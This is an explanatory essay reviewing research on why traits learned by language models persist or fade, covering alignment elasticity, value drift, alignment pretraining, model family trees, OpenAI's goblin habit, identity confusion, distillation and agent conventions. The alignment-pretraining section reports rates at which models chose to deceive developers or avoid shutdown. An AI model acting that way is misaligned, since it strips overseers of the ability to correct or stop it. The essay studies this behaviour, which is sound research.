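### The pull of pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models easily lose traits taught by demonstration, because further training tends to return the models to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They call this tendency elasticity and derive it by treating a language model as a program for compressing files.

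If a model gives a token probability *p*, a good compressor can store that token in −log₂ *p* bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Adding up the bits gives the training loss, apart from the base of the logarithm. A model that predicts a dataset well therefore compresses it well.

Ji and colleagues then treat all of a model's training as compressing three datasets together: the huge pretraining set *D*₁, the small set of demonstrations *D*₂, and a still smaller set *D*₃ used for later fine-tuning. Because the model has limited capacity and each dataset counts in proportion to its size, the best compressor devotes most of its capacity to *D*₁. They compare this to a region that gives resources to its big city before its villages.

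As *D*₃ grows, the model compresses both of the other datasets less well. According to their theorem, compression worsens faster for the demonstrations than for the pretraining text, by a factor of the order of

*k* = |*D*₁| / |*D*₂|

where the bars denote size. LIMA's demonstrations came to about 750,000 tokens, so with a pretraining set of a trillion tokens, *k* would be about 1.3 million. Ji and colleagues liken the datasets to two springs joined end to end. A pull on the pair stretches the soft spring a long way and the stiff one hardly at all, and the stretch multiplied by the stiffness is the same for both. Dataset size plays the part of stiffness.

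The argument treats the datasets as if the model learned them all at once, but developers train on them in sequence, and the last stage may include none of the earlier text. The factor *k* also depends on an assumption about how probability is spread over possible responses, which Ji and colleagues name as the theory's main limitation. The factor disappears in a simpler case where each dataset always gives its own single answer to the same prompt, because adding the third dataset would lengthen the code for the other two answers by the same number of bits.

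Their experiments give the idea some support. In one, they fine-tuned Llama models and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and later copies on earlier copies' answers. In all 27 comparisons, the loss was lower when they trained a later copy back towards the base model. With Llama 2 7B and one set of demonstrations, for example, the loss was 0.167 when the third copy trained on the first copy's answers, and 0.235 when the first trained on the third's. Some differences were tiny, though, and the earlier copies' answers may have been easier for any model to predict.

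In another experiment, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B learned to write positive film reviews from 1,000 to 10,000 examples and were then trained on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive examples wrote more positive reviews at first, but their positivity scores fell faster during the negative training and ended lower. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

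Fine-tuning could produce the fast fall without any pull towards pretraining, because it pushes hardest on words to which the model assigns low probability, and a thoroughly positive model assigns very low probability to negative words. This doesn't explain why the most positive models ended up the most negative, which is the stronger evidence for elasticity. But those models had just been trained on negative examples, so their turn to negativity also reflects that training. A clearer test would train the model on unrelated text after the positive reviews and check whether its tone returned to that of the base model.

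Later fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training.

If Ji and colleagues are right, traits that a model learns from a contractor's demonstrations are easy to replace because there are so few demonstrations. Traits learned from a parent would be just as easy to replace if the parent supplied equally few.

### Which stage sets a model's opinions

Some habits learned from demonstrations last through the rest of a developer's usual training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions expressed by four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models went through fine-tuning and then preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. At intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or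 opposed.

Fine-tuning changed the models' opinions early and in line with the data. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the smallest Llama's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with most of the change in the first 9 percent of training. Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, raised that probability by 0.01 and the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Of the relevant examples sampled, 72 percent of WildChat's were neutral and 67 percent of Alpaca's were supportive. Neither dataset was built to teach political opinions.

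Preference training on a standard dataset with three common methods, PPO, DPO and SimPO, then changed the probability of a supportive answer as follows:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal. That seems fair for most of them, but the three largest exceed the 0.15 by which Alpaca had increased support on immigration.

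They suspected that opinions changed little because the better and worse answers in standard datasets usually express the same opinion and differ mainly in style. To test this, they generated pairs of opposing answers to 9,453 prompts. When the supportive answer was marked as better, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15. When the opposing answer was marked as better, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. PPO changed almost nothing in either case, probably because it penalises a model for departing from its fine-tuned version.

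The opinions in the first experiment therefore lasted largely because the later data hardly challenged them. The prediction about parents concerns traits that resist competing ones, and ordinary preference training provides only weak competition. The same may be true of Gemini. Google DeepMind found its fine-tuned and production versions very similar, but reinforcement learning may have been able to change its safety behaviour even if it did not.

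### Values from pretraining

Bhatia and colleagues did not study pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and gave some of them extra documents about AI systems that behave well or badly in high-stakes situations. The extra documents made up about 1 percent of the text. The researchers then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in situations where an AI could, for example, deceive its developers or avoid being shut down.

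A model trained without extra documents chose the bad action 45 percent of the time, and one trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose it 9 percent of the time. Both then received the same training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. The effect of the documents survived these demonstrations. When a prompt then told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the first chose the bad action 34 percent of the time and the second 9 percent.

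Documents about badly behaved AI had no such lasting effect. They raised the rate of bad choices from 45 to 51 percent at first, but after the further training, the model given these documents behaved better than the one given no extra documents. This suggests that learning something early isn't enough to make it last.

Good examples also worked when they came late. Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI to one model's training only in the last 1 percent before the demonstrations. After the demonstrations and preference pairs, it chose badly 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for a model that had read about ten times as many of these documents, spread throughout its training.

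These models are small, and the tests offered only two answers. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from adding the same documents late in a model's pretraining. The effects of the bad examples tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. In more realistic tests of how the model conversed and carried out tasks, good and bad examples led to similar scores.

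Researchers can find a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, and strengthen or weaken the trait by shifting the activity along that direction. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions found early in the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B can still be used this way in the finished assistant. The model has kept its representation of the trait, but it may show the trait more or less often than before.

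There is less evidence on deliberately trained character. *Open Character Training* (2025) gave models a personality through distillation, then fine-tuned them on texts in which the model reflects on itself. The researchers started a conversation with a reply from the original model, then had the trained model continue it. Models with both kinds of training stayed in character more often than models with distillation alone. This tests whether a character withstands a change of tone within a conversation, but further training might still remove it.

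### Order, amount and variety

Where habits from pretraining last longer than habits from demonstrations, the reason may be that pretraining comes first, uses far more text and covers far more subjects, rather than who wrote the text. Experiments that vary only the order, amount or breadth of training show that each can matter.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) varied the order of training while keeping the amount fixed. A Qwen model wrote short first-person comments on about a tenth of the documents in a 500-billion-token pretraining set, judging each document by a written list of values. One 3-billion-parameter model trained on these comments throughout pretraining, while another trained on the same comments only in the final stage. Both then received the same 300,000 demonstrations. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, the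 model trained on comments throughout chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the other. In a pair of smaller models with less pretraining, the gap was only about 4 points.

Minder and colleagues then trained the models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All the models followed the values less well afterwards, though those with early comments still followed them better than the others. Mixing in 3,000 of the original demonstrations largely restored the values in every model.

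The early comments' advantage on the dilemmas also largely depended on later demonstrations written in the same style as the comments. But some of what the model had read in pretraining affected its behavior without any demonstration. When the researchers removed every demonstration that cited a particular article in the list of values, the model with early comments still cited that article at 21 percent of its usual rate, while a model without comments never cited it.

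In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect of order with knowledge of music. They gave small models a fixed amount of text about music, varied how much of it came in pretraining rather than in a separate later stage, then trained all the models on chemistry. Models that saw more of the music text in pretraining were worse at predicting such text before the chemistry training, but better afterwards. A test straight after training can therefore be a poor guide to how much a model will retain after further training.

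In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) started the same safety measures after 0, 20 or 60 percent of pretraining. With ordinary text generation, the most robust models were often those where the measures started at 20 or 60 percent rather than at the beginning.

Variety also affects whether a model retains a fact, and variety in the later training can matter more than variety in the original lesson. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a model one of 24 facts, either by repeating a statement or by using varied examples, then taught it ten more facts in one of the same two ways. The table shows how often the model still got the original fact right.

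| How the original fact was taught | Later facts taught by repetition | Later facts taught through varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Teaching the later facts through varied examples improved retention by an average of 37.6 percentage points. How the original fact was taught made almost no difference.

The subject of the later training can be just as important. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 synthetic texts expressing compassion for animals, after which the model scored 60.2 percent on a test of that compassion. Fine-tuning on up to 5,000 general demonstrations reduced the score to 35.7 percent, while the same number of programming demonstrations left it at 65.2 percent, not reliably different from before. The main comparison used only 30 questions, but the drop was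 large. Anyone who used just one of these datasets to measure retention would have drawn the wrong general conclusion.

Training settings also affect how much a model retains. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that changing only the learning rate (the size of each weight update) and the number of examples per training step let Qwen2.5 7B keep substantially more of its earlier abilities while learning a new task about as well.

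Earlier training can change what a model learns from a demonstration. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different explanations of the same cheese preferences, one based on affordability and the other on support for America. They then fine-tuned both models on identical demonstrations of those preferences. One model came to favour affordable things in general, and the other American things. Because the demonstrations were identical, they could not explain any later difference in how well the two models kept their values.

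*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) is the closest existing test of whether it matters who writes the demonstrations. It compares the effects of fine-tuning models that handle both images and text on their own reasoning and on reasoning written by GPT-4o. The models forgot less of their earlier knowledge when they trained on their own reasoning. The paper attributes the difference to perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. The models found their own reasoning less surprising, so learning from it disturbed less of what they already knew. The experiment measured what new demonstrations erase, not how long their effects last, but it suggests that a change of writer can affect forgetting through the wording alone.

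### An experiment that changes only the writer

A useful experiment would have different writers demonstrate the same habit in their own words. If their texts were identical, there would be nothing to test, because the loss does not depend on who wrote the text. The habit should be easy to check and fairly rare in the base model, such as mentioning one drawback of anything the model recommends.

| Writer | Route |
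|---|---|
| The company's previous model | Vertical |
| Paid contractors with guidelines | Oblique |
| Another company's older model | Oblique |
| Unpaid volunteers of the users' generation | Horizontal |
| Another company's current model | Horizontal |

The labels follow the readings most favourable to each route. Including demonstrations from both people and models under the oblique and horizontal routes would help to separate the effect of the route from the effect of whether a person or a model wrote the demonstrations.

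Every writer would answer the same 500 requests for recommendations. Checkers who didn't know the source would reject any answer that didn't mention a drawback, and the writer would try again. The researchers would then train copies of one base model with the same prompt order, number of tokens and settings. They would need to take particular care over when the demonstrations appear in training, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that models retain a trace of when they learned something.

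Next, each copy would receive further training on either programming demonstrations, to test whether the habit fades when nothing opposes it, or recommendations that never mention a drawback, to test whether it resists replacement. These recommendations should come from new writers, so that the set doesn't resemble one of the original sources more than the others.

Retention could be calculated as

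*R* = (*after* − *base*) / (*taught* − *base*)

where each term is the share of answers that mention a drawback. If the base model did so in 10 percent of its answers, the newly taught copy in 80 percent and the same copy after further training in 45 percent, *R* would be 35/70, or one half. The researchers should also report the three shares separately, because copies that learned the habit to different degrees could have the same *R*.

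One run for each kind of writer would not be enough, because results vary by chance and any one group of contractors has its own quirks. If *R* varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, detecting a difference of 0.05 between two kinds of writer with 80 percent probability would take about 16 runs for each. If every run used fresh answers, the contractors and volunteers would have to write 8,000 answers per group, or 16,000 in total. That is somewhat more than the 12,725 prompts in OpenAI's 2022 training set, so a large developer could afford the experiment.

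If the prediction about parents is right, *R* should be highest for the previous model's demonstrations, especially when the further training opposes the habit. If it is, the researchers should repeat the comparison with answers that are equally long and equally probable under the base model. This would remove any advantage that came from length or probability. If an advantage remained, shared weights might be the cause, since they can let one model pass traits to another. Repeating the experiment with a learner built from a different base model would test that.

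A final set of runs could move the contractors' 500 demonstrations into the last part of pretraining and change nothing else. Comparing the change in *R* with the differences in *R* between writers would show developers who want a habit to last whether it matters more who writes the demonstrations or when the model sees them.

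## How traits persist and spread from model to model

Persistence is a property of a population, and researchers have studied it in two kinds of population: released models, which acquire traits through training, and groups of agents, in which copies of a finished model exchange messages.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish models for others to download and adapt. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models there, and Gilestro puts the total above three million by 2026. Developers who fine-tune a published model and upload the result can list the original as its parent. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants in a tree five generations deep.

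Laufer and colleagues used each model's metadata, short labels for its licence, languages, task and so on, as a stand-in for DNA. Models from the same family had more similar labels than models paired at random. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent had labels that were, on average, more similar to each other's than to the parent's.

Random copying errors would not produce this pattern. Suppose that a fifth of a parent's children change some label, all to the same new value. Each child then matches the parent with probability 0.8, and two siblings match each other with probability

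0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

If four fifths of the children make the change, two siblings still match with probability 0.68, but a child matches its parent with probability only 0.2. When there is a single alternative value, siblings are more alike than parent and child only if most of the children have changed.

Many of the changes had a consistent direction. Licences differed in 15 percent of about 320,000 parent-child pairs, and 84 percent of those changes fitted a single ordering, broadly from restrictive company licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, to more open ones. Some of these changes apparently breached the parent's terms. Child models listed fewer languages than their parents, and the listed languages shifted towards English. Their documentation was about half as long, and around 30 percent of derivative models had documentation with a phrase such as "automatically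 generated".

If every line changed its licence at the average rate of 15 percent per generation and never changed back, 44 percent of lines (0.85⁵) would still have the founder's licence after five generations. That is fast change for a trait with a single parent. However, the uploader chooses the licence, which does not pass through the weights, and training software often fills in the documentation. Siblings can therefore resemble each other because their makers use the same tools and want the same things, even if no sibling copied another.

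### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, a habit that grew from one release to the next. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and it rose further with GPT-5.4.

Much of this came from an optional personality called "Nerdy", which accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as common per response in Nerdy answers as in all others. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reinforcement learning score meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to favour answers with creature words. The habit also spread beyond that personality. As creature words became more common in Nerdy training samples, they rose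 by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions.

The habit then entered later training through reused outputs. OpenAI describes a loop in which a model's answers from reinforcement learning become demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the habit even more frequent. Its researchers found many examples with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. They also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

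In its account, OpenAI confirms that the fine-tuning data contained the habit, but does not say how much of the increase the data caused or which model wrote the examples. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected that model directly.

In this loop, a scoring system selects which answers become training examples, much as hiring selects teachers in Boyd and Richerson's argument. A slight preference can therefore build up over several rounds. This trait spread fast for one passed down a single line of models, going from a curiosity to a nuisance in about five months.

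### Models that give another company's name

Some models, when asked who they are, give the name of a rival developer's assistant. Because the name comes from outside the model's own lineage, it is the closest equivalent among released models to a trait learned from a peer or an unrelated elder.

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found that 7 of 27 models misstated their identity or origin. They attributed these mistakes to hallucination rather than copying because the models' outputs had different statistical patterns. This comparison is good evidence that no company had simply relabelled another's model. It is weaker evidence against distillation, since a model trained on some of a rival's answers may still write differently overall.

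A much larger survey, *Who do LLMs self identify as*, put eight short questions to 190 models in eight languages. About 60 percent of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but only about 8 percent of all answers contained a wrong name, and the median model gave one less than 1 percent of the time. When three versions of Moonshot's Kimi (K2, K2-0905 and K2.5) gave a wrong name, it was Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in roughly 95 to 100 percent of cases. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name 88 percent of the time but used more than a dozen different ones. Kimi's consistency suggests that its errors have a particular source, while Perceptron seems to lack a settled identity.

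Distillation is an obvious possible explanation in Kimi's case. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses Kimi's developer, Moonshot, along with DeepSeek and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek, whose V3 model has called itself ChatGPT, offers a different explanation for what its models picked up from OpenAI's. It says in a statement in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* that it trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers from OpenAI models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company also told referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. Both Anthropic and DeepSeek have an interest in which explanation people believe.

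Web text can lead a model to misidentify itself even without deliberate distillation. A commenter on an earlier survey, *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, noted that some models trained on text from before 2022 claim to be Siri or Alexa, which are unlikely to have written demonstrations for training any model. When asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in reply to one question and DeepSeek in reply to another.

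The experiment in *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* suggests that the two causes work together. The researchers collected different models' answers to 1,000 everyday requests, removed any that mentioned a model or an AI company, and fine-tuned other models on the rest. The base version of OLMo 3 32B called itself Claude in 4.0 percent of answers before training and in 52.8 percent after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers. Training on GPT-4o's answers raised the share in which it called itself GPT from 25.6 to 70.5 percent.

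Even training on human-written answers to the same requests raised the rate at which the model claimed to be GPT to 45.5 percent. These demonstrations brought out a trait that their writers had not put in them. They taught the model to answer as an assistant, and it had already learned in pretraining that assistants are usually called ChatGPT.

The teacher's writing style was the main cue for its name. When the researchers rewrote Claude's answers in "caveman" English ("Brazil have many cities") and trained three models on them, nearly all of the effect disappeared in two of the models. The effect was also larger in base models with more recent pretraining data, and it did not appear in Pythia, which has the oldest data. Pretraining apparently links a writing style to a name, and distillation then trains the model to write in that style. Kimi's consistent claims fit distillation from Claude,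 but they are weak evidence of its scale, since training on 1,000 answers can have a large effect. The experiment was exploratory, with one run per setting and 22 questions about identity.

A model can adopt another model's name without adopting its opinions. After training on Claude's answers, a large Qwen model called itself Claude 40.3 percent of the time, but it still described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers on the subject. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* found that Kimi K3 also resembled Claude in some ways but not others. Kimi K3 was about as unwilling to lie for a reward as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but so was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so this trait may not have come from Claude. Sonnet introduced honest answers with phrases like "I want to be direct with you" 88 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for Kimi K3.

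Claude's name has appeared in Kimi K2, K2.5 and K3. Each version may have inherited the name from the one before or picked it up again from outside. In either case, a trait that came from another company's model lasted through several releases instead of being quickly replaced.

### Conventions among agents

Released models influence one another only through training data, but agents can do so by exchanging messages. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of agents play a naming game. In each round, the program paired two agents at random, and each picked a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent's prompt listed its last few results, usually five, and did not mention the wider group.

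Groups of 24 agents settled on a single letter, and with three of the four models they did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 also reached agreement. In the two-letter games, agents repeated their first choice 99.4 percent of the time if it succeeded and switched 97.3 percent of the time if it failed. Some letters won far more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference between them.

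Once a group had agreed, the convention usually lasted indefinitely. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how many dissenters it would take to overturn it by adding agents that always used the other letter. The number depended on the model and on whether the group had started with the letter that usually won (strong) or the other one (weak).

| Model | Group size | Dissenters needed against the weak letter | Dissenters needed against the strong letter |
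|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weak letter without any dissenters. For comparison, Flint Ashery and colleagues cite a threshold of 25 percent dissenters in a similar experiment with people. The models are old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. But agents learned only from their peers in every case, so the range shows that knowing transmission is horizontal helps very little in predicting how easily a trait is replaced.

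Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models in the experiment may have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models, when asked, took it for a game between two players. If agents had rigidly kept the first letter that worked, the whole group could not have agreed, because different pairs start with different letters. Memorising the outcome also would not explain why committed dissenters could overturn an agreement. This is a good answer to the claim of memorisation, but the models may still have learned from text that repeating a success is sensible, which Flint Ashery and colleagues accept.

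The experiment is a limited test of persistence because no agent ever left the group. Newcomers would probably conform quickly, since they would start with an empty memory, and if they picked the wrong letter they would fail and then almost always switch. The convention could then outlast the agents that established it.

### What survives a hundred retellings

Transmission chains do replace the learner at every step. As in the game of telephone, one agent receives a text, passes on its own version and has no further part. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps in which the agents rephrased a text, continued it or took inspiration from it. They measured each version's length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity (how rude or disrespectful it was), then fitted a line relating the end of a chain to its beginning:

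*final* = *I* + *s* × *initial*

If the slope *s* is 1 and the intercept *I* is 0, the chain preserves the property. If *s* is 0, every chain ends at the same value wherever it began. If *s* is between 0 and 1, texts move towards *I* / (1 − *s*), which Perez and colleagues call an attractor. In an invented example where *s* is 0.2 and *I* is 800 characters, the attractor is 1,000 characters, and a text that began at 3,000 would end at 1,400.

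Attractors were stronger for toxicity than for length, and stronger when the instructions left agents more freedom. A text's original length was therefore more likely to influence later versions than its original toxicity. Perez and colleagues also found that fine-tuning could move an attractor or change its strength. Demonstrations can thus affect which traits survive among agents, even though the agents learn nothing permanent.

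In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote a 195-word news story about a city renovating its libraries and tracked 26 details in it. They sent the story through 100 chains of 100 steps each, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and told each agent to share the important parts with the next.

On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived. Most of the losses came in the first 20 steps, after which the number settled at about nine. If the chains had gone on losing details at the early rate, the expected number left after 100 steps would have been

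26 × (9/26)⁵ = 0.13

or almost none. The surviving details were therefore much more durable than the rest. They were mainly what Ghafouri and Ferrara call narrative anchors, a group that covers people, places, organisations and the sum of money. Hedges, quotations and attributions tended to disappear. In other chains, cautious and confident texts converged on moderate confidence, emotional language became flatter, and weaker but valid arguments dropped out when stronger ones were present. Human readers found the final texts more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

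Agents were told to share what is important, which encouraged them to drop details, so they would probably keep more under a different instruction. Independent chains also tended to lose the same kinds of detail, so the losses were unlike the accidental ones in Gilestro's account of drift.

Every agent in a chain had a single source, as a child does in the simplest model of vertical transmission. The story still lost most of its details quickly. It then hardly changed, because the remaining content was the kind that the language model tends to repeat.

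Neither the naming game nor the chains changed any model's weights. An agent's convention exists only in the record of past rounds in its prompt, so deleting that record deletes the convention, and a new model does not inherit it. These experiments can show which traits spread or survive while agents are talking, but not whether a trait learned from demonstrations would last, unless a developer trains a later model on the agents' conversations, as OpenAI did with answers that mentioned goblins.

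### Removing a habit in one release

Speeds are hard to compare across these cases because a generation can last months for a company's releases and seconds for a chain of agents. Even so, the cases do not differ by transmission route as predicted. Goblins multiplied quickly within one company's line of models, while conventions among peers could last indefinitely.

Developers can also intervene on a far larger scale than parents or peers can. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. OpenAI also removed the reward that had favoured creature words and filtered those words out of its training data. Its account includes no results from a model trained after these changes, so it does not show that the filter worked. Li and colleagues report that the Chinese company iFlytek had already corrected its Spark model, whose output had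 appeared to name OpenAI as its developer.

The fastest correction took at most three days. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that Kimi K3 called itself Claude in 4 of 10 runs on 17 July 2026, and Kimi in all 10 runs on 20 July. If the true rate of Claude claims had still been 40 percent, the chance of seeing none would have been 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 percent. Moonshot probably changed something on its servers rather than training the model further.

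An instruction to suppress a habit may hide it without removing it from the weights. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins by GPT-5.5 in Codex, its programming tool, then published a command that deletes the instruction for users who want the mentions back. A hidden habit could return in a successor built from the same weights. In principle, it could also spread through subliminal learning, in training data that never mentions it.

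Filtering the training data goes further, and a small extension of the earlier calculation about reused outputs shows how much difference it can make. Let *x* be the share of relevant training examples that show a habit, and ρ the share of examples that the previous model writes. Suppose that the developer replaces a fraction *f* of that model's habit-bearing examples with clean ones, and that other sources, such as the web or a rival's model, add a share *h*. If each model reproduces its training data in proportion, the next release has

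*x*′ = ρ(1 − *f*)*x* + *h*

With ρ = 0.9, *h* = 0.01 and no filter, the habit settles at 0.01 / 0.1 = 10 percent, ten times the amount that enters from outside with each release. A filter that removes nine tenths of the old model's examples of the habit cuts it to 1.9 percent in the next release, and a perfect filter cuts it to 1 percent. Inheritance from the old model therefore slows change only while the developer does not filter the inherited examples.

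The remaining 1 percent comes from outside sources, and it will return in every release until the developer filters those sources too. Because a company controls its own old outputs but not the web, a habit it has noticed may be easier to eliminate if it came from the company's previous model than if it keeps arriving from outside. The usual prediction is the reverse, that traits learned from parents are harder to eliminate than traits learned from peers.
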